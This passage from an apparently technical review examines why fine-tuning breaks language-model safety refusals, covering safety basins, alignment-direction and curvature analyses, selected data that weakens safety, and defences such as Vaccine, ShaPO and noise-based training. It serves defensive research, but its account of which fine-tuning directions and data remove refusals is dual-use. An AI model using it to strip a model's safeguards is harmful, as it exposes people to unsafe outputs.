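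A comparison of two coding data sets is better controlled. Betley and colleagues had found that a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws also gave hostile and dangerous advice on unrelated questions, but a model trained on secure answers to the same requests did not. Chen and colleagues computed the gradient of each data set for Qwen2.5-7B and moved the model's weights along each one. The MMLU basins were about equally wide in both directions, but the safety basin was much narrower in the insecure-code direction.

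Because the two data sets share their prompts, the difference probably comes from the security flaws in the answers. This suggests that a direction can damage refusals selectively even if the training data contains no answers to openly harmful requests. The evidence for selectivity is limited. The comparison included only one other ability, general knowledge (measured by MMLU), and other abilities may be more fragile. Under random noise, for example, Qwen2.5-7B's programming had a narrower basin than its general knowledge. Each curve also comes from one direction in one model.

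### The narrow safety basin

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, start from the direction of alignment itself:

d_aligned = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

Here θ_aligned is the chat model and θ_unaligned is the base model it was made from. Cosine similarity measured how closely this direction matched the weight changes from fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 10 to 500 harmful examples. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

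The harmful updates had an average cosine of 0.00063 with the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful updates are closer to perpendicular to the alignment direction than expected by chance, and that this direction therefore encodes safety.

The cosine of 0.0085 for random directions is hard to explain. Two random directions in a space of d = 7 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.000012. The reported value would fit vectors with roughly 10,000 entries, so Yang and colleagues may have averaged over small blocks of weights. If their figure for harmful updates covers the whole model, it is about 50 times the chance level, and the conclusion reverses. Either way, a cosine near zero is weak evidence of anything special, because nearly every direction in such a large space is almost perpendicular to any given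 one.

In a second, more direct measurement, Yang and colleagues moved three models along the alignment direction and along harmful directions, and recorded the largest α at which the models still met a safety threshold.

| Model | Range along the alignment direction | Range along harmful directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
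| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call the resulting shape a narrow safety basin. Formally, it is the set of pairs (α, β) for which

S(θ + α d_aligned + β d_harm) ≤ threshold, with |α| ≤ ε₁, |β| ≤ ε₂ and ε₁ much larger than ε₂

Both directions are normalised, and S is a measure of harmful output, such as the attack success rate (ASR). The original safety basin is defined the same way, but with two random directions and no requirement that one range be longer than the other.

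Yang and colleagues say they follow Peng and colleagues' method, so α is presumably a fraction of each layer's norm. If so, a change of about 1% in a harmful direction is enough to break Llama-2's refusals. In Peng and colleagues' example, a random change had to reach 25% before Llama-2 began to write a virus tutorial.

The case that the alignment direction is unusually safe is weaker. The published ranges include no random direction for comparison, and Llama-2's range of 13% could easily be shorter than its range under random noise. Moving backwards along the alignment direction by its full length turns the chat model into the unaligned one, so refusals should weaken on that side. The formula records the largest |α| that passes on either side, so the recorded range can be long even if refusals fail after a short move backwards.

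Yang and colleagues also tested the idea while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 examples, 90% from a news classification task and 10% harmful. When they penalised the part of the weight change perpendicular to the alignment direction, unsafe answers fell from 17.6% to 4.0% and accuracy on the task stayed at 84.3%. When they penalised movement along the alignment direction instead, unsafe answers remained common at every penalty strength.

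This contrast could have arisen even if the alignment direction had nothing to do with safety. The cosine between a harmful update and the alignment direction is 0.00063, so only 0.00063², or about 0.00004%, of the update's squared length lies along that direction. If the method projects onto a single line, penalising the perpendicular part restrains nearly the whole update, and penalising the parallel part restrains almost nothing. Repeating the experiment with a random direction would show whether the choice of direction matters.

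### Whether any direction belongs to safety alone

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) ran similar controls with many directions at once in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. For five Llama and Qwen models, they ranked the directions in each weight matrix by how much alignment had changed the matrix along them. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in the top-ranked directions.

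The top directions contained no more of the harmful updates, measured by squared length, than random directions did. But the parts of the updates in the top directions had more effect on both mathematics and harmful answers. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are sensitive to training in general and not specific to safety.

The top directions had a small extra effect on harmful answers in the two models whose scores appear in the main text. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, with three-quarters of the directions kept, Llama-3.2-1B scored 3.66 with the top directions and about 3.55 with either random control. The smallest Qwen model scored 1.90 with the top directions and 1.92 and 1.83 with the controls. These differences are too small to show that alignment directions are especially dangerous, but the directions clearly don't protect the model, since harmful updates confined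 to them still made it more harmful.

In another experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mix of one-fifth harmful examples and four-fifths mathematics. Removing the top alignment directions from the fine-tuning update made the model less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Its mathematics declined more steeply than when they removed random directions, without a correspondingly larger gain in safety. These results weaken the case for a safe corridor along the alignment direction, although the experiment removed many directions and AsFT's corridor follows only one.

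Measurements along straight lines may also miss damage that develops as fine-tuning changes direction. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can begin perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety and still end up moving along them, because the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends its path. In that analysis, the drop in alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long does 16 times the damage. The first few updates could therefore look harmless in a directional test.

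Several studies, including one described in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), find that safety depends on a small share of a model's weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* looks for a similar concentration in the curvature. It approximates the curvature for each weight matrix with an empirical Fisher matrix, which averages products of gradients, and takes the largest eigenvalue. It does this separately for refusals and for correct answers to science questions to test whether curvature is higher for safety than for other abilities.

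In the original model, the sharpest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science answers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the worst-direction curvature for refusals 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the same fine-tuning raised the curvature for science answers only 1.2-fold.

Low curvature before fine-tuning gave refusals little protection. Extra safety training on about 10,000 examples cut the worst-direction curvature for refusals roughly a hundredfold in most layers and reduced the ASR to 0%. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the ASR to 59.6%, compared with 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the extra safety training. Safety training also makes refusals more confident, so the flattening effect of confidence that Walter and colleagues described may explain part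 of this gap between curvature and robustness.

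## Why fine-tuning updates do not behave like random noise

Random noise can move a model's weights a long way without weakening its refusals. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples can remove most of those refusals even though it usually moves the weights much less, so the damage must depend on the direction of the change.

### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Chen and colleagues measured Euclidean distances between Qwen2.5-7B and several related models. The table's last column compares each distance with 251, the norm of noise with σ = 0.003, which they treat as the basin's radius.

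| Change to the weights | Distance | Share of 251 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench, learning rate 0.000001 | 0.071 | 0.03% |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 | 1.3% |
| From the chat model to its pretrained base model | 25.98 | 10% |
| From the chat model to the developers' later version, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152.06 | 61% |
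| From Qwen2.5-Math-7B to DeepSeek's fine-tuned version | 358.99 | 143% |
| From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,820.83 | 725% |

The longer Alpaca run moved the weights 1/80 as far as the noise did, and the AdvBench run moved them about 1/3,500 as far. Chen and colleagues write that fine-tuned models always lie within the basin, but the distances in the last two rows exceed its radius. The last row is the distance between two separately pretrained models, which they included only for comparison.

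The AdvBench run moved the weights a distance of 0.071, but the paper gives no safety score for the resulting model, so the effect of that change on refusals is unknown. The plot for this run shows only what happens along the same direction once the change is scaled up to the length of the noise. The run also used only ten steps at a tiny learning rate, so the small distance is weak evidence about harmful data itself. On Alpaca, a learning rate about three times as high moved the weights more than 12 times as far.

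The base model is better evidence that a small weight change can be enough to remove safety training. It has had no safety fine-tuning, yet its distance from the chat model is only 26. Random noise with σ = 0.001 has a norm of 84, and every tested answer stayed safe at that level. The base model is therefore closer to the chat model than the noisy models are, although going back to it also removes the ability to chat. Qwen2.5-7B-1M is almost six times as far from the chat model as the base model is, and Chen and colleagues found that refusals held up about as well along its direction as under random noise.

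The norm of the noise is misleading here because, at σ = 0.003, the noise typically moves the weights by only 0.003 along any one direction chosen beforehand. The AdvBench run moved them by 0.071 along its own direction, about 24 times as far. Noise would need a σ of about 0.071 to move them that far along the same direction, but Qwen2.5-7B could no longer write a working program even at σ = 0.006.

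Chen and colleagues compared random noise with fine-tuning on a much smaller model, a version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights that they had pretrained. They measured its loss on the kind of web text it had learned from. Adding noise with a norm of about 113 to the weights raised the loss from 3.05 to 3.13. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the loss by the same amount but moved the weights a distance of only about 1.1, roughly a hundredth as far. At that same distance, fine-tuning on three other data sets raised the loss to between 4.27 and 5.04. This test measured text prediction rather than refusals, but it shows that distance alone predicts damage poorly.

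### A guarantee that covers any direction

Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage from any update of a given length, whatever its direction. They use randomised smoothing, a method from research on adversarial examples, which replaces the score of one model with the average score of many noisy copies:

s(θ) = average of S(θ + ε)

S is the share of harmful prompts that a copy handles safely, and each entry of ε is an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance D, from θ₀ to θ₁, then

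s(θ₁) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s(θ₀)) − D/σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard Gaussian distribution is below x. Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

The formula describes the worst possible arrangement of safe and unsafe weights. Suppose that 90% of the noisy copies of the original model are safe. In the worst arrangement, the unsafe 10% are exactly the copies that the noise has pushed more than 1.28σ in the direction of the update. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by 1.28σ in that direction, half of the noisy copies of the new model fall beyond the same boundary and are unsafe, so the average score drops to 0.5.

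With σ = 0.003 and an initial smoothed score of 0.9, the guarantee works out as follows.

| Distance moved | Guaranteed smoothed score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.002 | 0.73 |
| 0.0038 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.071 (the AdvBench run) | practically 0 |

The guarantee is mathematically correct but too weak to cover real fine-tuning. The guaranteed score falls to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.004, and the longer Alpaca run moved the weights more than 800 times that far. Chen and colleagues list 0.01 as the radius of the guaranteed region, but at that distance the formula guarantees only that 2% of answers will be safe. Guaranteeing 50% there would require an initial smoothed score of about 0.9996.

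They acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the guaranteed region, and correctly point out that a model can go well beyond it unharmed if its update avoids the worst direction. In that case, the model is unharmed because of the update's direction, not because of the guarantee.

The guaranteed distance is so short because it depends on σ, the amount of noise along one direction, not on the noise's total norm of 251. The distance grows in proportion to σ, so a wider basin would lengthen it. But to guarantee a score of 0.5 after the AdvBench run, the model would have to score 0.9 under noise with σ of about 0.055, which is nine times the level that reduced its programming score to zero.

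The guarantee also covers only the average over copies of the fine-tuned model with noise added to their weights, not the fine-tuned model itself. That model could stop refusing even if most of the noisy copies still refuse. The guarantee would apply only if the user added noise to the weights before running the model, and someone trying to remove its safeguards has no reason to do that.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a single noisy copy is enough in practice. Their supporting theorem requires a limit on how fast the score can change as the weights move. A score that counts safe answers jumps whenever an answer changes from safe to unsafe, so it has no such limit.

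### Why a random update should be almost harmless

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* takes a different approach. Instead of limiting the damage from every update, it tries to explain why training finds the damaging ones. Its main tool is the Fisher matrix, which describes how sensitive a model's answers are to small changes in the weights:

F = average of ∇log p(y | x; θ) ∇log p(y | x; θ)ᵀ

The average runs over prompts x from the safety data and answers y drawn from the aligned model. If that model already gives the ideal answers, a small weight change v lowers their average log-probability by about

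½ vᵀFv

F therefore measures the curvature of safety, and its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the directions to which safety is most sensitive.

A random step of length r in a model with n weights does average damage of r² · trace(F)/(2n), the same as the average-case formula for a minimum but with F in place of H. If only d directions matter, a random step typically has a fraction d/n of its squared length in those directions. For example, if ten of 7 billion directions are sensitive, a random step of length 1 moves the weights by about 0.00004 within those ten. The paper's theorem implies that a random update is almost harmless in such a large space.

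The paper treats this result as a baseline that real fine-tuning contradicts. If updates were like random steps, training on harmless data would hardly ever weaken refusals, and any damage would build up gradually. But in earlier experiments the paper cites, fewer than 100 steps of ordinary instruction training sharply reduced refusals. In another cited experiment, pruning a selected 3% of weights destroyed a model's safety, while pruning a random 3% had almost no effect.

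### How training could bend towards sensitive directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that when the gradient of harmless training data has no component along the sensitive directions, this protects the model only at the start of training, because the gradient changes as the weights move.

Suppose a model has two weights, b and s, which both start at zero. Safety depends only on s and falls by 50s² as s moves away from zero. The fine-tuning loss is −b − bs. At the start, its gradient points entirely along b, so the first small step changes only b. But the slope along s is −b, so once b has risen, gradient descent increases s too. After a short training time t, b is about t and s is about t²/2. At t = 0.1, s is 0.005 and safety has fallen by 0.00125. At t = 0.2, s is 0.02 and safety has fallen by 0.02, which is 16 times as much.

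The general argument has the same form. If g is the fine-tuning gradient at the start and K is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, then for small t

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½ t² K g

The paper assumes that g has almost no component along the sensitive directions but that K g does have one. Movement along those directions then grows as t², and damage grows as the square of that movement, or t⁴. If γ is the strength of the pull from K g, weighted by the curvature of safety, the predicted damage is at least about γ²t⁴/8.

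This law would help explain why refusals seem to fail suddenly. Damage grows very slowly at first and then fast, and a judge's verdicts don't change until compliance becomes more likely than refusal.

The theorem assumes that a few directions account for nearly all the curvature of safety, that the initial gradient nearly avoids them, and that the pull towards them is strong enough. The main proof also assumes that the aligned model gives exactly the ideal distribution of safe answers, though an appendix weakens this to a condition on the curvature nearby. The theorem treats training as plain gradient descent in infinitely small steps, whereas real runs take larger steps on random batches and usually use optimisers that rescale the gradient.

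The paper calls the loss of alignment inevitable under these conditions, but it doesn't test the fourth-power growth. It also doesn't measure γ for any model, because computing the second derivatives would take too much compute. The proof leaves an error term proportional to t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴ (ten times as large at t = 0.1), so the error can outweigh the predicted damage in the period the law is meant to describe. The bending mechanism is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish the fourth-power law for real models.

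### What the experiments support

The experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* test two narrower claims, that a few directions have most of the curvature and that fine-tuning updates do more harm when they overlap with those directions. To test the first, the researchers compressed the gradients of 100 safe answers with a random projection and computed F for each weight matrix. The eigenvalues fell off steeply. A matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so the method guarantees some concentration, but the steep fall within those 100 is still some evidence for the first claim.

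For the second point, they calculated an overlap score:

overlap = (RΔw)ᵀ F (RΔw)

Δw is the weight change from fine-tuning, and R is the random projection. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on seven data sets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. A judge model then rated the models' answers to the 520 AdvBench prompts on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
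|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Reckless advice about money | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Wrong or poor medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
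| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap was much larger for bad advice and harmful answers than for the harmless data sets. The selected Alpaca examples were an exception. They made both models much more harmful, but their overlap was not clearly higher. With LoRA, the overlap had no clear relation to harm. The researchers suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, so curvature measured before fine-tuning becomes a poor guide.

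The overlap score also grows with the square of the update's length, so a high score can come from a longer update rather than a worse direction. The formula needs the finished weight change, so the score can help explain damage after a fine-tuning run but, unlike a noise test, can't rank models before fine-tuning.

The paper concludes that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but the table contradicts this. Llama's score was 1.11 before LoRA training on summaries or mathematics and 1.10 after.

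*When Safety Routing Breaks* tested whether avoiding harmful directions at the start is enough. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients had the lowest cosine similarity to the gradient of openly harmful training data. The attack success rate reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. In a version with 256 extra safety examples, the rates were 54.2% and 83.0%. Choosing examples this way reduced the damage, but more than half of the harmful requests still succeeded.

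A second selection method gave weaker protection, and in a version trained on about 10,000 safety examples it did worse than random choice (70.6% against 63.4%). These results would be expected if training starts in a harmless direction and later turns towards harmful ones. They don't prove that it does, because the chosen examples, though the least similar available, may still have been similar enough to do damage directly.

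The same paper suggests why small updates can have such large effects. It measures the strength of refusal and compliance tokens after each layer, just before the model writes its first token. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger. Fine-tuning may therefore need only to make compliance stronger than refusal, without erasing what the model had learned about harmful requests.

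Recovery was correspondingly easy. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%, and starting each answer with a fixed apology cut it from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000 safety examples. The apology result is weaker evidence because almost any fluent model will tend to continue an apology with a refusal. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the margin by which refusal had led compliance. This doesn't establish that the damage began there, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next token.

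### Drift towards unsafe behaviour

Two other studies tracked the direction in which models moved during training. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning tends to undo whatever training came last. On this account, early training strongly shapes a model's behaviour and alignment shifts it only slightly, so later training on almost anything tends to move the model partway back.

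The study used the model's training history to define a reversion direction in its activations, then measured the cosine between this direction and the drift during fine-tuning on harmless data. The cosine was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. In all 24 measurements, it exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. Blocking movement along that direction lowered harmfulness at step 100 from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss on the new task.

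This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it left the model displaced in the opposite direction instead of only stopping the drift. The final cosine fell from 0.65 to −0.21, and this overshoot past zero may account for part of the benefit. The paper does not claim that the reversion direction is the only one that matters for safety.

These measurements concern activations. A model's weights may barely move towards their earlier values even when it returns to something like its old behaviour. Chen and colleagues' longer Alpaca run covered a distance of 3.14, while the base model was 26 away, so even moving straight back would have covered only 12% of the way. Yang and colleagues found that harmful updates to Llama-2-7B were nearly perpendicular to the direction of alignment.

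Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights directly. They made two harmful versions of a starting model by training it on unsafe answers, and a safer version by training it to prefer safe answers. Subtracting the starting model's weights from each version's weights gave two danger directions, V_danger, and one safety direction. To check these directions, they moved the model's weights along each one, and its safety fell or rose as expected.

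They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, and at each step t calculated

p(t) = (θ_t − θ_0) · V_danger / ‖V_danger‖

The distance the weights had moved towards the harmful version, p, rose steadily for both danger directions, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. By the time p reached about 6, the model's safety score had fallen only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model leaving its safety basin.

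Some of the movement towards danger may reflect the type of training rather than its content. The danger directions came from supervised fine-tuning on written answers, as did the Dolly run, whereas the safety direction came from preference training. Two supervised runs might share a component simply because both teach a model to imitate answers. One could check this by measuring how far the Dolly run also moved towards a model fine-tuned on other harmless answers. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the directions that mattered for harmful answers also mattered for mathematics, which gives reason to expect such an overlap.

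The timing in both studies also differs from the fourth-power theory, in which movement along sensitive directions starts near zero and then accelerates. Wang and colleagues found that movement was fast at first and then slowed, and the reversion study found substantial alignment after one update. Neither study measured the sensitive directions of the Fisher matrix, so the theory could still be right about those. But the results fit a simpler explanation, in which harmless training moves the model towards harmful behaviour from the beginning and refusals fail only when the accumulated change crosses a threshold. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* also allows for this as a separate case, in which damage grows with t² instead of t⁴.

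### When benign fine-tuning stays inside the basin

Benign fine-tuning can do more damage than a random weight change of the same length. The fine-tuning loss measures only performance on the new data, so a run can lower it while weakening refusals. Chen and colleagues argue that random noise should do at least as much damage, because benign fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. But in their own GPT-2 experiment, fine-tuning did more damage than a random change a hundred times as long.

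Many real fine-tuning runs are short or mild enough to leave refusals intact. Of the 138 harmlessly fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues tested, 54 did not become at least ten points more compliant with harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* shows how much the outcome depends on the amount of data and the method. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

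| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama with about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen with about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

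Short LoRA runs left the refusals of both original models intact. Longer runs still did little damage to Qwen's refusals, but a run with 5,000 examples removed many of Llama's. Full fine-tuning on just 100 examples broke the refusals of every version. It also lowered the original Llama model's general knowledge score from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qwen's refusals collapsed even though it lost fewer than five points on the same test.

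The kind of data also matters. Qwen2.5-7B's basins were narrower in the Alpaca direction than in the direction of its developers' later version. The reply therefore holds best for light training, especially with LoRA, and for data close to what the model has already learned, and is least reliable for full fine-tuning on general instructions.

Chen and colleagues expect larger models to be safer because their basins are wider and because, in theory, their weights need to move less to learn a new task. In the theory of "lazy training", a sufficiently wide network can fit new data with almost no change to any weight. As the network gets wider, its outputs change almost linearly with its weights, and the total distance the weights move shrinks relative to their initial size.

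But the network still learns the new task, such as summarising dialogues or solving equations, so a very small change to its weights must be enough to change its answers substantially. A change that small may also be enough to stop the model refusing.

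## Whether training against perturbations protects against fine-tuning

If tolerance of weight perturbations makes refusals resistant to fine-tuning, then training a model to tolerate perturbations should make its refusals more resistant. Such training tests cause and effect better than comparing the scores of existing models, because those models differ in many other ways. Researchers have trained language models against random noise, single worst-case steps and whole simulated fine-tuning runs. How well the training protects a model against fine-tuning depends mainly on which kind of weight change it simulates.

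### One small model trained six ways

Chen and colleagues pretrained the 127-million-weight version of GPT-2 six times. One run used AdamW, a standard optimiser, without perturbations. Two used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) with radii of 0.1 and 1.0, and two used continuous dropout with σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.4. The sixth used Gaussian noise on the weights, with the loss

L(θ) = −average of log p(x; θ + ε)

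where each entry of ε is a Gaussian draw with σ = 0.01. At every step the program adds fresh noise to the weights, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This is the update used in adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), with a random change in place of the worst one.

The researchers then tested how much each model forgot of the web text it was trained on. They either added noise of up to σ = 0.035, which has a norm of about 394, or fine-tuned the models, which moved the weights a distance of up to 3.9. The table shows the loss on the original web text before any change, under the largest noise, and after the longest fine-tuning on three data sets. C4 is another collection of web text.

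| Pretraining method | No change | Largest noise | Fine-tuned on C4 | Fine-tuned on mathematics | Fine-tuned on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |
| SAM, radius 0.1 | 3.06 | 6.62 | 8.64 | 8.10 | 8.21 |
| SAM, radius 1.0 | 3.08 | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
| Dropout, σ = 0.1 | 3.06 | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 | 11.72 |
| Dropout, σ = 0.4 | 3.23 | 3.72 | 7.60 | 7.47 | 7.87 |
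| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |

Chen and colleagues describe a "strict correspondence" between resisting noise and resisting forgetting. Gaussian training fits that description, with the lowest loss in every column after the first. Light dropout (σ = 0.1) contradicts it. Compared with AdamW, it lowered the loss under the largest noise from 7.41 to 4.97 but raised the loss after the longest C4 run from 8.53 to 10.42. After fine-tuning on mathematics or code, the dropout model's loss exceeded 10.8, the loss from guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. SAM with the smaller radius also tolerated noise better than AdamW but did slightly worse after all three kinds of fine-tuning.

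Across the six models, the rank correlation between loss under noise and loss after fine-tuning is 0.60 for C4 and 0.49 for mathematics and code. With only six models, a correlation below about 0.89 can't be distinguished from chance.

The longest runs may also be unrepresentative of ordinary fine-tuning. C4 resembles the original web text, so a loss above 8 after training on it suggests that the run badly damaged the model. When training on C4 had moved the weights by only 0.56, the loss was 3.51 for AdamW, 4.24 for light dropout, and between 3.10 and 3.40 for the other four. Light dropout still looks harmful, but both versions of SAM now do better than AdamW.

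SAM with radius 1.0 beat Gaussian training on C4 and code until the weights had moved about 2.25, although it tolerated noise much less well. This may be because SAM trains against steps of length 1.0 along a gradient, much like a short fine-tuning run. The Gaussian noise typically moved the weights by only 0.01 along any such direction.

Gaussian training kept some of its advantage over AdamW in a longer experiment with 300,000 pretraining steps. Fine-tuning on Alpaca then raised the loss on web text from 2.97 to 3.37, compared with a rise from 2.94 to 3.49 for AdamW.

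All of these figures measure language modelling, and refusals may behave differently. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained with Gaussian noise learned Alpaca almost as fast as the AdamW model and forgot less. This is possible because a model can learn to follow instructions and still predict web text. Harmful fine-tuning, however, trains the model to comply with the kind of prompt it is supposed to refuse. A model that learns this data at the usual rate is unlikely to keep refusing similar requests, so a defence has to slow that learning or stop it from generalising to new prompts.

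To test the causal claim on refusals, a researcher could add Gaussian noise during safety fine-tuning and check that random noise then removes fewer refusals than before. They would then apply the same harmful fine-tuning to this model and an undefended copy.

### Raising the loss on the safeguard

Alignment-stage defences change the safety training before release to make later tampering harder. Some perturb the model in the direction that makes its refusals less likely, then train it to refuse anyway. This requires harmful prompts and refusals, but no examples of compliance.

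*Vaccine* (2024) perturbs hidden states, the activations that pass from layer to layer, on the premise that harmful fine-tuning weakens refusals by shifting them. The program first runs the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals and computes the gradient g_l of the refusal loss with respect to the hidden state h_l of each layer. It then runs the model again with every hidden state shifted in the damaging direction:

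h̃_l = h_l + ρ g_l / ‖g_l‖

Finally, it updates the weights with the gradient from the second run. The formula applies SAM's one-step search to activations, with ρ as the size of the shift. This version, from *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, normalises each layer separately.

For a single input, a shift δ in the hidden state has the same effect as a change to the next weight matrix:

W(h + δ) = (W + W δ hᵀ / ‖h‖²) h

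But Vaccine can shift each prompt's hidden states in a different direction, whereas fine-tuning applies the same weight change to every prompt. The simulated shifts may therefore be quite different from those that fine-tuning causes.

The original paper reports that Vaccine significantly reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning on partly harmful data, with a minor drop in ordinary performance. It lists extra computation and weak results with reinforcement learning from human feedback as limitations. Vaccine also uses a lot of memory because it stores activations, gradients and perturbations for every layer. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) reduces memory use by perturbing only selected layers.

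Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, perturb the weights themselves. (They are not the team behind *AsFT*.) They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to give the safer of two answers a higher probability. A simple classifier learns to tell safe from unsafe answers by the model's final activations, and the program picks the 1% of neurons that line up best with it. Training then solves

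min_θ max_ε L_pref(θ + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ and ε limited to those neurons

where L_pref is the preference loss. The researchers call the method ShaPO. They limited the perturbation because fewer than 0.5% of neurons, chosen this way, accounted for over 80% of the rise in worst-case loss.

On four collections of unfamiliar harmful prompts, Llama-3-8B had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 22.9% after DPO and 1.4% after ShaPO. Most of that improvement came from a better preference loss, since Dr.DPO, a DPO variant designed for unreliable labels, reached 2.1% without weight perturbation. With the ordinary DPO loss, perturbing the selected neurons lowered the ASR from 28.8% to 26.3% by one judge and from 16.9% to 14.1% by another. Perturbing all the weights lowered it to 26.8% and 15.1%, and perturbing random neurons made almost no difference.

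ShaPO also reduced the largest curvature of the loss along the safety-related directions, from 9.5 with Dr.DPO to 6.2. Yang and colleagues estimate that the model stays safe up to a distance of about

√(2(τ − L) / λmax)

where L is the current loss, τ is the loss at which behaviour becomes unsafe, and λmax is the largest curvature. With L and τ held fixed, the drop in curvature would lengthen that distance by only 23%. The main experiments covered unfamiliar prompts and mislabelled training data, so they don't show whether the extra distance helps against fine-tuning.

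Liu and colleagues used random perturbations. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training and then added "zeroth-order refinement", which estimates the slope of the loss by testing weights on either side of the current ones:

g = v · (L(θ + βv) − L(θ − βv)) / (2β)

The vector v is a random Gaussian direction, and β sets the distance. The average of g over many draws of v equals the gradient of the same Gaussian-smoothed loss that Chen and colleagues trained on. The refinement used about a third as much memory as ordinary training because it doesn't compute gradients directly.

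Most of the gain came from the ordinary safety training. Under the strongest weight noise, the HarmBench classifier's ASR was 16.7% for the original model, 12.0% after the ordinary training and 10.7% after refinement of the most sensitive layers. The difference between the last two is too small to be reliable with about 300 prompts. When the researchers refined all the layers instead, the ASR under this noise stayed exactly the same according to all three judges.

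Refining all the layers helped more with four-bit weights, where the classifier's ASR fell from 9.0% to 6.7%. In one comparison, the refinement lasted only ten steps, which can move the weights along only ten random directions out of billions, so a large effect would have been surprising. The reported tests covered noise and quantization, but not fine-tuning of the refined model.

SAM has a more direct test in unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. A relearning attack fine-tunes the model to bring that knowledge back. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) applies SAM to this problem, which in its basic form means solving

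min_θ max_ε L_forget(θ + ε) + λ L_retain(θ), with ‖ε‖ ≤ r

L_forget is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, and L_retain is low when it has kept everything else. The paper compared SAM with other ways of smoothing the loss. Smoothing significantly improved resistance to relearning, and SAM was particularly effective. Smoothing also made the models more resistant to jailbreak prompts.

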